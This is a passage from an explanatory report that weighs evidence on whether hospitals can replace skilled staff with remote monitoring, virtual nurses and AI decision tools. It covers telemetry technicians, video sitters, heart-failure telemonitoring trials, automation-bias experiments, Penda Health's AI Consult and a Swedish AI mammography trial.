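TELESCOPE's records could help answer the question about skill. Remote intensivists made 151,723 recommendations, and the local teams accepted 74% of them and declined almost 40,000. In some of those refusals, someone at the bedside may have caught an error because they knew something the remote doctor did not. In others, the team may have rejected good advice. A hospital that runs tele-ICU could ask independent intensivists to review a sample of its own refusals before deciding that it can do without the staff who made them.

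## Judging remote monitoring and virtual nursing

Outside intensive care, remote staff usually have less information about the patient. A telemetry technician sees a heart tracing, a video observer sees a room, and a virtual nurse talks to the patient through a television or tablet. Ordinary wards hold far more patients than intensive care units, so a hospital can save more by cutting posts on those wards. Most of the evidence again comes from hospitals that added a remote service to their existing staff.

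### Following one abnormal heart rhythm

Telemetry is continuous heart monitoring for patients who can usually move around. Electrodes on the chest connect to a small transmitter that sends the tracing to a screen elsewhere. Suppose a woman recovering from a heart attack goes into ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart that can lead to cardiac arrest within minutes. Software in the monitor recognises the pattern and raises an alarm. Monitors have done this for decades, so an "automated" system may differ from an older one mainly in who receives the alarm.

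In many hospitals a technician watches a bank of screens on or near the ward and calls the nurse when something looks wrong. Others send the tracings to a central unit in another building, where technicians do the same by telephone for patients from many wards. In the newest arrangement nobody watches the screens, and the alert goes straight to the nurse's phone. According to AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on the quality of care, some small hospitals without a dedicated watcher have intensive care nurses watch other units' monitors while looking after their own patients.

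| Event | Technician near the ward | Central off-site unit | Alert straight to the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electrode comes loose | Technician tells the nurse | Technician phones the ward | Nurse gets one more alert |
| Brushing teeth imitates a dangerous rhythm | Technician recognises it, or has someone look in | Technician has to judge from the tracing | Nurse has to go and check |
| The dangerous rhythm is real | Technician calls the nurse | Technician phones the nurse or the emergency team | Nurse sees the alert if free to look |
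| The nurse does not respond | Technician finds someone else | Technician phones again, or phones someone else | A second nurse gets the alert, if the hospital has set this up |
| The rhythm drifts but stays within the alarm limits | Technician may notice the change | Technician may notice, but has more patients to watch | Nobody notices unless the software looks for trends |

A technician who screens alarms may dismiss a real one as false, but also keeps false alarms from taking up the nurse's attention. Suppose a ward's monitors raise 100 alarms a day, of which 10 are real. If the technician passes on nine of the real ones and ten of the false ones, the nurse gets 19 calls, about half of them real. Without the technician, all ten real alarms reach the nurse, but so do 90 false ones. If the nurse then gets to only eight of the real ones in time, that is one fewer than the technician would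 have passed on, even though the new system transmitted every alarm.

### Central monitoring at the Cleveland Clinic

The most detailed figures on central monitoring come from the Cleveland Clinic, which opened an off-site unit for its main campus and three regional hospitals. It wanted to reduce alarm fatigue, in which staff stop reacting to alarms because they hear them constantly. According to the clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue, saves lives*, professional organisations had identified monitoring low-risk patients as a chief cause of alarm fatigue, so the clinic also set criteria for who should be on telemetry.

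In 2016, Daniel Cantillon and colleagues published the results of the first 13 months. Cardiovascular Business reports that the unit received orders for 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. That is about 17 notifications per nursing unit per day.

Staff called the emergency team to 3,243 patients. In 979 of them, the heart rate or rhythm had changed during the previous hour. The central unit correctly reported 772 of these changes (79%) and missed or misreported about one in five. Catch rates for people who watch screens are rarely published. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* describes the 79% as a share of all emergency calls, but 772 is only 24% of 3,243. Most of the patients had no such change in the hour before the call. They may have been struggling to breathe or becoming confused, which someone at the bedside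 usually has to notice. In the same study, around 42% of notifications came from lead failure, lost signal and similar faults, which ward staff also have to fix.

The technicians could also call the emergency team directly. They gave advance warning of 27 cardiac arrests, and the team restored circulation in 25 of those patients, or 93%. Cleveland Clinic's *Outside interest mounts, new algorithm promises scalability* calls this a survival rate, but many patients whose circulation returns die before they leave hospital. This makes the figure hard to compare with the survival rate for all American adults who had a cardiac arrest in hospital, which was less than one in four in 2013, according to The Hospitalist. The clinic's figure also covers only patients whose hearts had given some warning. With so few patients, the confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%.

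There were 126 cardiac arrests in the 13 months before the change and 122 in the 13 months after, while the average number of patients on telemetry fell from about 670 to 580. This is reasonable evidence that a hospital can take low-risk patients off telemetry. It is weaker evidence about who should watch the rest, because the clinic introduced the unit and the criteria together and kept its ward nurses.

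A comparison of wards with and without a monitor watcher would be more useful to a hospital that wants to eliminate the job. *Effect of dedicated monitor watchers on patients' outcomes* (Funk et al., 1997) found no difference in most outcomes, though patients had fewer episodes of sustained ventricular tachycardia when someone was watching. The study is nearly 30 years old and deaths on such units are rare, so it could easily have missed a real benefit, but the direct evidence for keeping these jobs is still thin.

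The number of patients per technician also matters. In *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, Segall and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned technicians to watch between 16 and 48 simulated patients, and those with 48 were slower to respond to a lethal rhythm. A hospital that merges several wards' screens into one room could therefore catch fewer problems, even if staff qualifications stay the same.

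Houston Methodist, a chain of nine hospitals, has trained staff review alerts from remote monitoring before they reach the ward. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) describes a centre that follows some 2,000 to 3,000 patients who wear a small sensor for vital signs. Technicians pass alerts to remote intensive care nurses, who can send the hospital's rapid response team. The benefit of this arrangement is unproven. Pooled trials of continuous monitoring on ordinary wards gave an odds ratio of 0.71 for major events or complications, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.31, and the reviews reached different conclusions about deaths.

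### Using AI to filter alarms

Sending alarms straight to nurses would be much safer if software could silence the false ones first. Teams in the 2015 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a public competition, were asked to build such filters for life-threatening rhythms in intensive care. Experts had judged 456 of the 750 training alarms (61%) to be false, including 252 of the 341 for ventricular tachycardia but only 9 of the 140 for an extremely fast heart rate. A filter would therefore help most with ventricular tachycardia, but silencing a real alarm for that rhythm could be fatal.

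The organisers scored each filter like this:

Score = (true alarms passed + false alarms silenced) ÷ (true passed + false silenced + false passed + 5 × true silenced)

The factor of five penalises a filter for silencing a true alarm. Suppose a filter silences 80% of the false alarms in the training set and 5% of the true ones. It stops 365 false alarms and 15 true ones, and scores 80%, compared with 39% for no filter. Nurses would have a much quieter shift, but no alarm would sound for 15 patients with dangerous rhythms.

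A technician still watching the screen could catch some of those 15, but without one, whatever the filter misses goes unnoticed unless a nurse happens to be looking. A hospital should therefore ask the supplier what share of true alarms the filter silences for each type of rhythm, measured on the hospital's own monitors.

Current software is surely better than the filters of 2015. The AI that Johnson and colleagues tested on outpatient recordings missed far fewer critical rhythms than technicians did, but it raised more false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem on a ward, because a nurse has to leave another patient to check each one, whereas a cardiologist can review those from a two-week recording in an office.

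Suppliers tend to advertise time saved. Pennic (2026), in *TigerConnect Smart Room Suite*, says that a product combining alarms, nurse calls, location tracking and digital whiteboards saves 12,500 nursing hours a year at Lee Health, a health system in Florida. That is about 34 hours a day, or the working time of about six full-time nurses. If the savings come from fewer wasted walks, patients may well benefit. But the figure doesn't measure missed alarms, and a hospital that uses it to justify cutting six nursing posts loses the time the product saved.

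### The telemetry technicians in Springfield

Mercy Health's hospital in Springfield, Ohio, is phasing out its telemetry technicians, as Wilkins reported in November 2026. The hospital says the new technology will "deliver real-time patient data directly to caregivers" and support more direct, responsive care. A representative of the technicians' union, SEIU District 1199, told the local television station WDTN that the union was meeting administrators to "determine next steps" for the people affected.

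The article says that AI will replace the technicians, but the hospital's quoted statements do not mention AI, and neither the article nor the statements name a product. The hospital could be sending existing alarms to nurses' phones, adding an AI filter, or moving the monitoring to a central unit elsewhere. If it only forwards the alarms, nurses would receive every false alarm the technicians used to stop. A filter would block many of these but might also block some real alarms. A central unit would keep a person watching, but from further away.

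Mercy Health's job advertisement, *Telemetry Tech*, gives a better idea of what could be lost. The technician interprets the monitors, reports changes in a patient's baseline rhythm, documents data and supports the registered nurse. Reporting a change from baseline is harder to automate than reporting a breach of a limit. A drop in heart rate from 85 to 55 over an afternoon may not trigger an alarm set at 50, but a technician who has watched the patient since morning could find it odd and call the nurse.

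The alert would move from a technician to a nurse with more training but less time to look at it. A nurse may read the rhythm more accurately and will know which drugs the patient has had, but cannot read it while washing someone in another room. The hospital could settle much of the argument by publishing how long staff took to reach patients with a dangerous rhythm before and after the change, on day and night shifts. It should also say who will watch the monitors when the network fails.

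### Video observers in place of sitters

A sitter stays in the room with a patient who is likely to fall, wander off or pull out a tube. With video monitoring, one observer watches several such patients at once, speaks to them through a loudspeaker and calls the nurse if talking does not work. The observer can spot a confused man putting his legs over the side of the bed as quickly as a sitter could but, unlike a sitter, cannot put a hand on his shoulder. If he doesn't listen, somebody else has to be close enough to reach him.

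Video sitting to prevent falls is the best-studied form of remote nursing work. Gorbenko, Bailon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting*, count 12 studies of it between 2009 and 2021. Greeley and colleagues (2020) reviewed the alternatives to sitters in *Sitters as a Patient Safety Strategy to Reduce Hospital Falls*. Hospitals that used video needed fewer sitters, and falls stayed level or decreased, but the evidence was weak. The evidence that sitters prevent falls was no better. There is therefore a fair case for replacing sitters with video for this one task, especially where nobody would otherwise be watching the patient.

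Researchers chose to measure falls partly because they are easy to count. A sitter may also notice that the patient is breathing faster or has stopped making sense, but researchers studying falls would not record those catches.

In the survey by Muir and colleagues, 53% of bedside nurses said that virtual nurses at their hospital observed patients. Several doubted how closely the observers watched. One wrote that they "do not call fast enough", and another compared them to a bed alarm. A third reported often getting no reply when asking the observer for privacy before personal care, as the protocol required. A hospital can easily test for this by logging how long observers take to answer privacy requests at different hours and treating a long silence as a sign that nobody was watching.

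### Virtual nursing

Virtual nurses also handle work that needs a registered nurse's training, such as admission interviews and discharge teaching. Just over half of the nurses whom Muir and colleagues surveyed thought virtual nursing improved care, and fewer than half said it reduced their workload. The reported improvements were mostly small, with only 11% saying that care had improved by a lot and 8% that their workload had fallen by a lot. Another 10% said their workload had risen. The complaint that managers were trying to count virtual nurses in the staffing ratio was part of a wider theme, in which nurses described the service as a way to avoid hiring enough people for the ward.

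When a virtual nurse does the admission interview, the bedside nurse saves time but can lose a chance to catch errors later. Nurses praised virtual colleagues for taking over this long task, though one pointed out that "then you don't really know your patient". A nurse who has spent 20 minutes asking a man about his medicines and his life at home can compare how he seems at midnight with how he seemed then. A completed form contains the same answers, but the nurse has to open it and may not remember what it says.

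Khairat and Clipper (2025), in *Virtual Nursing and the Future of Workforce Sustainability*, note that the survey did not establish whether virtual nurses worked for the hospital or an outside company, or whether they wrote directly in the patient's record. Both factors could affect how useful the nurses were. At Mount Sinai in New York, where Gorbenko and colleagues interviewed 16 people about a pilot on a 35-bed ward, the virtual nurses came from a vendor and were relatively junior. Bedside nurses resisted them at first but came to find them helpful, and felt that their own overtime had fallen. But they had to search for the virtual nurses' updates to the care plan, and some did admissions themselves when a patient needed an interpreter, because a video admission could then take over an hour instead of about half an hour.

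Other programmes recruit experienced nurses. *Hospitals address shortage with virtual nurses* (2025), a University of North Carolina article about another study, reports a researcher's suggestion that new bedside nurses could learn from senior colleagues on video. A hospital that hires beginners as virtual nurses cannot promise that benefit, so anyone weighing a proposal should ask how many years of ward experience the virtual nurses have.

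#### No measurable difference at the Mayo Clinic

In *Evaluation of safety and care outcomes*, Savitz, Frederick and colleagues (2023) studied a programme in which an experienced virtual nurse helped the ward team at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. They compared changes in intensive care transfers, deaths and length of stay there with those at Mayo's hospital in Arizona, which did not have the service, and found no significant differences.

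This result does not prove safety, though supporters may present it that way. The estimate for deaths was an increase of 0.43 percentage points, with an interval from a decrease of 0.33 to an increase of 1.18. That range runs from about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to about twelve more. The first period ended in November 2019 and the second began in December 2020, so the pandemic could also have affected the two hospitals differently. The virtual nurse was added to the ward team, so the study did not test replacement.

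#### The nine-hospital study

A newer study, *Virtual nursing implementation and 30-day patient readmissions* (Khairat, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compared 4,662 discharges handled by a virtual nurse with 4,662 handled by the ward nurse at nine hospitals in the south-eastern United States. Within 30 days, 3.7% of the virtual nurses' patients had returned to one of the hospital system's emergency departments, compared with 13.3% of the others.

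The ward nurse offered the video discharge only to patients who were alert and responsive, and patients could refuse it. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex, insurance, urgency on arrival, a score for readmission risk and several other characteristics, but had no data on who had capable help at home or could follow a medicine list. Suppose that 4% of alert, well-supported patients return to hospital, whoever discharges them, and that 27% of patients who are confused or have nobody to help them return. If these higher-risk patients make up 40% of the in-person group and none of the virtual group, 13.2% of the in-person group and 4% of the virtual group would return, even if the virtual nurse made no difference. Matching on a risk score reduces this gap only to the extent that the score reflects patients' alertness and support at home.

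Repeat visits also inflated the result, because a patient discharged five times could count five times. When Khairat and colleagues kept only each patient's first eligible discharge, the rates were 4.7% and 7.3%, so the gap fell from nearly ten percentage points to under three.

They also compared the hospitals before and after each one introduced the service, counting all eligible patients whether or not they used it, so the result doesn't depend on who accepted the offer. Returns fell by 1.5 percentage points, a surprisingly large fall. If virtual discharge prevents 2.6 returns per 100 patients who use it, 57% of all patients would have to use it to lower the overall rate that much, and the researchers describe early uptake as relatively low. Either the service helps more than the smaller comparison suggests, perhaps by freeing ward nurses to look after everyone else, or something else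 improved in those hospitals at the same time.

Some benefit is plausible because the virtual nurses had all worked at the bedside in the same health system, and they could explain a medicine list without interruption and ask the patient to repeat the plan back. A nurse at the bedside with the same protected time might do equally well, and the study could not separate the effect of the video from that of the dedicated staff. Khairat, who led the study, and Clipper argue that virtual nursing should complement safe baseline staffing, not replace it. They add that American policy has not settled whether virtual nurses count toward staffing ratios.

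### Monitoring heart failure at home

Large randomised trials of home monitoring for heart failure have had opposite results, which makes them useful for asking whether it matters that skilled staff review the data. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly or fills poorly, and fluid builds up. Weight often rises days before the patient becomes breathless, so daily readings should give someone time to adjust the drugs.

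| Trial | Patients | Who acted on the readings | Result, monitoring against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF, United States, 2010 | 1,653 | Staff at the patient's cardiology practice, on weekdays | Readmitted or dead within 180 days: 52.3% against 51.5% |
| BEAT-HF, United States, 2016 | 1,437 | Registered nurses in a call centre | Readmitted within 180 days: 50.8% against 49.2% |
| TIM-HF, Germany, 2011 | 710 | Doctors at telemedical centres, day and night | Hazard ratio for death 0.97, not significant |
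| TIM-HF2, Germany, 2018 | 1,571 | Doctors and nurses at one centre, day and night | Hazard ratio for death 0.70 (interval 0.50 to 0.96) |

Tele-HF (Chaudhry and colleagues) and TIM-HF2 (Koehler and colleagues) fit the idea that skill matters. Tele-HF patients answered automated telephone questions about their weight and symptoms, and staff at their own clinic reviewed the answers during opening hours. In TIM-HF2, a centre received each patient's weight, blood pressure, oxygen level and heart tracing every day, and software sorted the readings so that staff saw the most worrying first. A doctor could then ring the patient, arrange a change of treatment or send the patient to hospital at any hour. Monitored patients in TIM-HF2 lost an average of 17.8 days a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular admissions, compared with 24.2 days for the others.

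The other two trials complicate this explanation. In BEAT-HF, run by Ong and colleagues, registered nurses reviewed the readings and coached patients by telephone, which made no difference to readmissions. The nurses had less power to change treatment than the German doctors, so a nurse who spotted trouble often had to persuade the patient or another clinician to act. But TIM-HF had doctors on duty around the clock, much as TIM-HF2 did, and it did not reduce deaths either. For TIM-HF2, Koehler's team narrowed eligibility to people who had been in hospital with heart failure during the past year and excluded those with major depression.

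Patients also cooperated less in Tele-HF than in TIM-HF2, and even skilled reviewers can't act on readings they don't receive. In Tele-HF, 14% of the patients assigned to the telephone system never used it, and by the final week only 55% were calling at least three times a week. In TIM-HF2, 97% of patients sent at least 70% of their daily readings.

TIM-HF2 therefore probably needed skilled staff with the authority to act to succeed, but such staff were not enough on their own, and no trial randomly assigned more and less skilled reviewers to the same readings. The difference between the groups faded in the year after monitoring stopped, which suggests that patients had been depending on the people at the centre. TIM-HF2 did not test a service in which a hospital uses the same sensors but has call handlers or automatic messages respond to them.

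## Testing whether fewer or less-trained staff can catch the AI's errors

No heart failure trial gave the same readings to more and less skilled reviewers, but some experiments with AI come close. Researchers show nurses or doctors cases with AI advice, make some of the advice wrong on purpose, and count how many people follow the wrong advice. They are testing for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

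These experiments measure how well people do when the AI is right and how often they catch its errors when it is wrong. A person who always follows the AI will be right whenever the AI is and will catch none of its errors. A hospital that combines the two results into one score may therefore think its staff are checking the AI when they are only agreeing with it.

### Nurses given misleading predictions

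The experiment closest to ward nursing is by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten patients in a simulation of remote monitoring. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's percentage estimate that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes pointing to relevant data, both, or neither. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10.

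The researchers scored participants on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose a nurse without AI gives emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4. A 60% improvement would widen that three-point gap to 4.8 points. A 100% deterioration would close it, so the nurse could no longer tell the two groups apart. A 120% deterioration would reverse it, and the nurse would rate the other patients slightly higher than the emergencies.

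The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy. When nurses saw a misleading prediction on those cases, they misjudged them too. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient, and do not attribute the errors to laziness or to people knowingly leaving the decision to the AI.

Explanations did not help participants much. The AI's notes sometimes pointed to data that contradicted its prediction, but participants still followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, found that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. A supplier's promise that staff can see the AI's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that they will notice when the AI is wrong.

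The figures of 96% to 120% come from the most misleading predictions, so they show how bad things can get but not how often that happens. Participants also had only a chart to work from, so the results apply most directly to staff at a video desk.

### How much experience protects

In the best-known comparison of more and less experienced staff, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, says the radiologists believed that the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

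*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. In some of these scans, the AI had marked harmless anatomy as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. The table shows how often readers at each level gave the correct mammogram rating and how often they rated the falsely marked brain scans as unremarkable.

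| Reader's experience | Mammogram, AI right | Mammogram, AI wrong | Brain scan, no AI | Brain scan, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The least and most experienced mammogram readers differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestions were correct, but by nearly 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that compared the two groups using only correct suggestions would conclude that it could employ the cheaper, less experienced readers with almost no loss of accuracy. On these figures, the switch would reduce the share of wrong suggestions its readers catch from about 45 in every 100 to about 20.

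Experience helped, but the most experienced mammogram readers still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI was wrong. On the brain scans, the AI's errors did not sway the most experienced readers at all. This may be because a false mark shows readers where to look, and an expert can recognise normal anatomy there. But each group had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn expert could have affected the result.

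The mammogram study has limits too. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, and the radiologists knew their answers would not harm any patient.

Morey and colleagues are more doubtful about experience, writing that neither years of practice nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because it included too few licensed nurses (12) to compare with its 450 students. *Cognitive reshaping* cites contrary evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check. This could explain some of the disagreement, because experience would help most where an expert can check the answer directly, as on a scan.

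None of these experiments tested nursing assistants. The less experienced participants in the imaging studies all read medical scans, and the students in Morey's experiment were training to be nurses. A hospital that wants to replace registered nurses with assistants therefore has no published figure for how often assistants catch the AI's errors, and the drop from nurses to assistants could be larger than the drop from senior to junior radiologists.

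### Doctors given faulty chatbot advice

A language model gives its advice in fluent prose, which may make an error harder to spot than a wrong number. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult versions with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

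The doctors given only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. This averages over all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the three with faulty advice was about 28 points. The effect of reading bad advice may be larger still, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

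The trial shows that doctors with 20 hours of AI training are still vulnerable to bad AI advice, even with more than 12 minutes per case. Less-trained staff who take only a short AI course would probably be even more vulnerable. The trial does not show whether the training helped, since every doctor had it, or how the doctors would have done without AI, since it compared bad advice only with good advice.

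Software may help people catch other software's errors. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors' reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9) than that of the doctors who saw only the advice.

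This safeguard is cheap, and hospitals should consider it. But the participants were doctors, who could examine the reasoning once a red light made them suspicious. A less-trained assistant who sees the red light may know only that something is wrong, and will need someone to ask. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green, and catching the mistake will again depend on the person's own knowledge.

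Staff may also read an image correctly but follow the AI's error when they plan the patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, scored their reading of each breast image separately from their plan for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees put the image in the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed the plan to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in 4.3% of evaluations. A test that scored only the readings would count the 19.4% as successes, although the AI's error would have reached the patient.

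Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier was barely better than chance at identifying which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These doctors evidently did not adopt the AI's output wholesale. But similar notes do not show how often doctors caught the AI's errors, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would also have produced them.

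### The strongest case for replacement

Even if all of these results are right, there is still a good argument for replacement. Suppose an experienced nurse working without AI misjudges 10 of every 100 cases, and an AI misjudges 3. A less-trained worker who follows the AI and catches only a fifth of its errors will leave 2.4 mistakes per 100 cases. Patients are much better off, even though the worker is poor at catching errors. An example like this is plausible because the AI that Johnson and colleagues tested on heart recordings missed far less than the technicians did.

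People also reject good advice from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which doctors with access to GPT-4 reasoned no better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. An expert who overrules a correct AI adds an error, so a hospital could get worse results from more confident staff.

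The comparison in the example leaves out giving the AI to the experienced nurse. If that nurse catches 45% of its errors, 1.65 mistakes remain per 100 cases. The AI then accounts for most of the improvement, and using cheaper staff adds 0.75 mistakes per 100 cases, which a board has to weigh against the money saved. Where no experienced person is available, as in many poor countries, the case for less-trained staff with AI is much stronger.

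### AI Consult in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied AI assistance at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The clinics are staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and who see patients without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's entries during the visit. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice the officer may open, and a red alert opens a window the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

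The officer makes a decision first and the AI then checks it for mistakes, which reverses the roles in the experiments with planted errors. This order probably leaves more room for the officer's own judgement than showing a prediction before the officer has thought about the patient.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half its officers. Independent doctors, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error, so the ratings are rough. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

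AI Consult also missed many errors. The doctors found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where its last signal on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last signal on the treatment was green. Errors were much more common after a final red signal (46.2% for diagnosis and 68.1% for treatment), so the colours were informative, but an officer who took green as proof that the plan was safe would often be wrong.

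The improvement took management effort as well as software. In the first weeks, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach officers and showed each officer how their record compared with others'. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. A hospital that buys the software but cuts the senior staff who would have done the coaching may not get the benefit.

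*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 Penda officers, who were again randomised to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. Patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

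The officers with AI wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, and the reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Better plans may also help patients less than hoped, since many illnesses in primary care clear up anyway.

A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 918 as mostly or completely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They also judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of those cases involved neutral or unsafe alerts, so at least 634 involved sound advice. The officers' main problem was therefore failing to act fully on good alerts.

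A hospital considering replacement also needs to know how often officers rejected the bad alerts, but 42 alerts are too few to estimate that rate precisely. If officers had rejected half of them, the confidence interval would run from about 35% to 65%. The trial also compared clinical officers with other clinical officers, so it can show what AI adds to less-trained staff but not whether they matched doctors.

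In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Njeri, one of Penda's officers, credits the tool with helping her find a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. She heard an abnormal whoosh through her stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Catching the defect depended on the AI, on an officer trained to recognise the sound, and on a specialist who could check the conclusion.

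### Ultrasound by nurses new to it

AI can also guide less-trained staff while they perform a scan. In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use*, Narang and colleagues (2021) asked eight nurses who had never performed a heart ultrasound to scan 30 patients each. The software told them how to move the probe and recorded the picture when it was good enough. Expert cardiologists judged that 98.8% of the scans could be used to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber, and 92.5% to assess the size of the right ventricle.

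This is good evidence that nurses with AI can take over part of a sonographer's work. The nurses had to obtain images, and a specialist who receives a blurred image can notice and ask for another. They did not have to interpret the images, so the study provides little evidence on whether they would have caught a wrong diagnosis by the software. If a clinic used the same nurses and let a second AI read the scans, it would be relying on the nurses to catch that AI's errors, which the study did not test.

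### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of AI in place of skilled work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomised about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In effect, the AI replaced the second radiologist for mammograms it scored as low-risk.

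The reader study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* explains why sorting scans with AI could go wrong. If the AI puts suspicious scans on one list, cancer will be more common there than radiologists are used to, and they may unconsciously change how readily they call a scan abnormal. On the low-risk list, a single radiologist might relax and miss a cancer that the AI also missed.

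The trial could detect such joint failures because it counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Few AI studies follow patients long enough to find what both the AI and the person missed.

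Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, according to Epocrates. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. AI also reduced the amount of reading radiologists had to do, by 44% in interim results, ecancer reported in January 2026.

These figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other group, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Finding slow-growing cancers earlier raises the detection rate even if they would not have become interval cancers, and some might never have caused illness. But the AI group also had fewer of the larger and more dangerous kinds of interval cancer, which suggests that some of the extra detection was useful.

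This trial is much better evidence for replacement than the tele-ICU trials, because it removed skilled work and then checked the outcome. It supports having fewer radiologists read each scan, but at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial didn't test whether less-trained staff, such as technicians, could read scans with AI instead.

### What the successes have in common

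The Swedish radiologists looked for one disease on one kind of image, and the American nurses had to produce a set of standard pictures. When tasks are this narrow, developers can train the AI on many examples like those it will be used on, and managers can list most of the ways it might fail.

The results could also be checked. A missed breast cancer usually becomes apparent in time, and a cardiologist can tell at once whether a scan is usable, so the hospital can work out how often the AI and its users were both wrong about the same case. When a patient dies of sepsis on a general ward, there is no such clear record of whether somebody should have noticed earlier.

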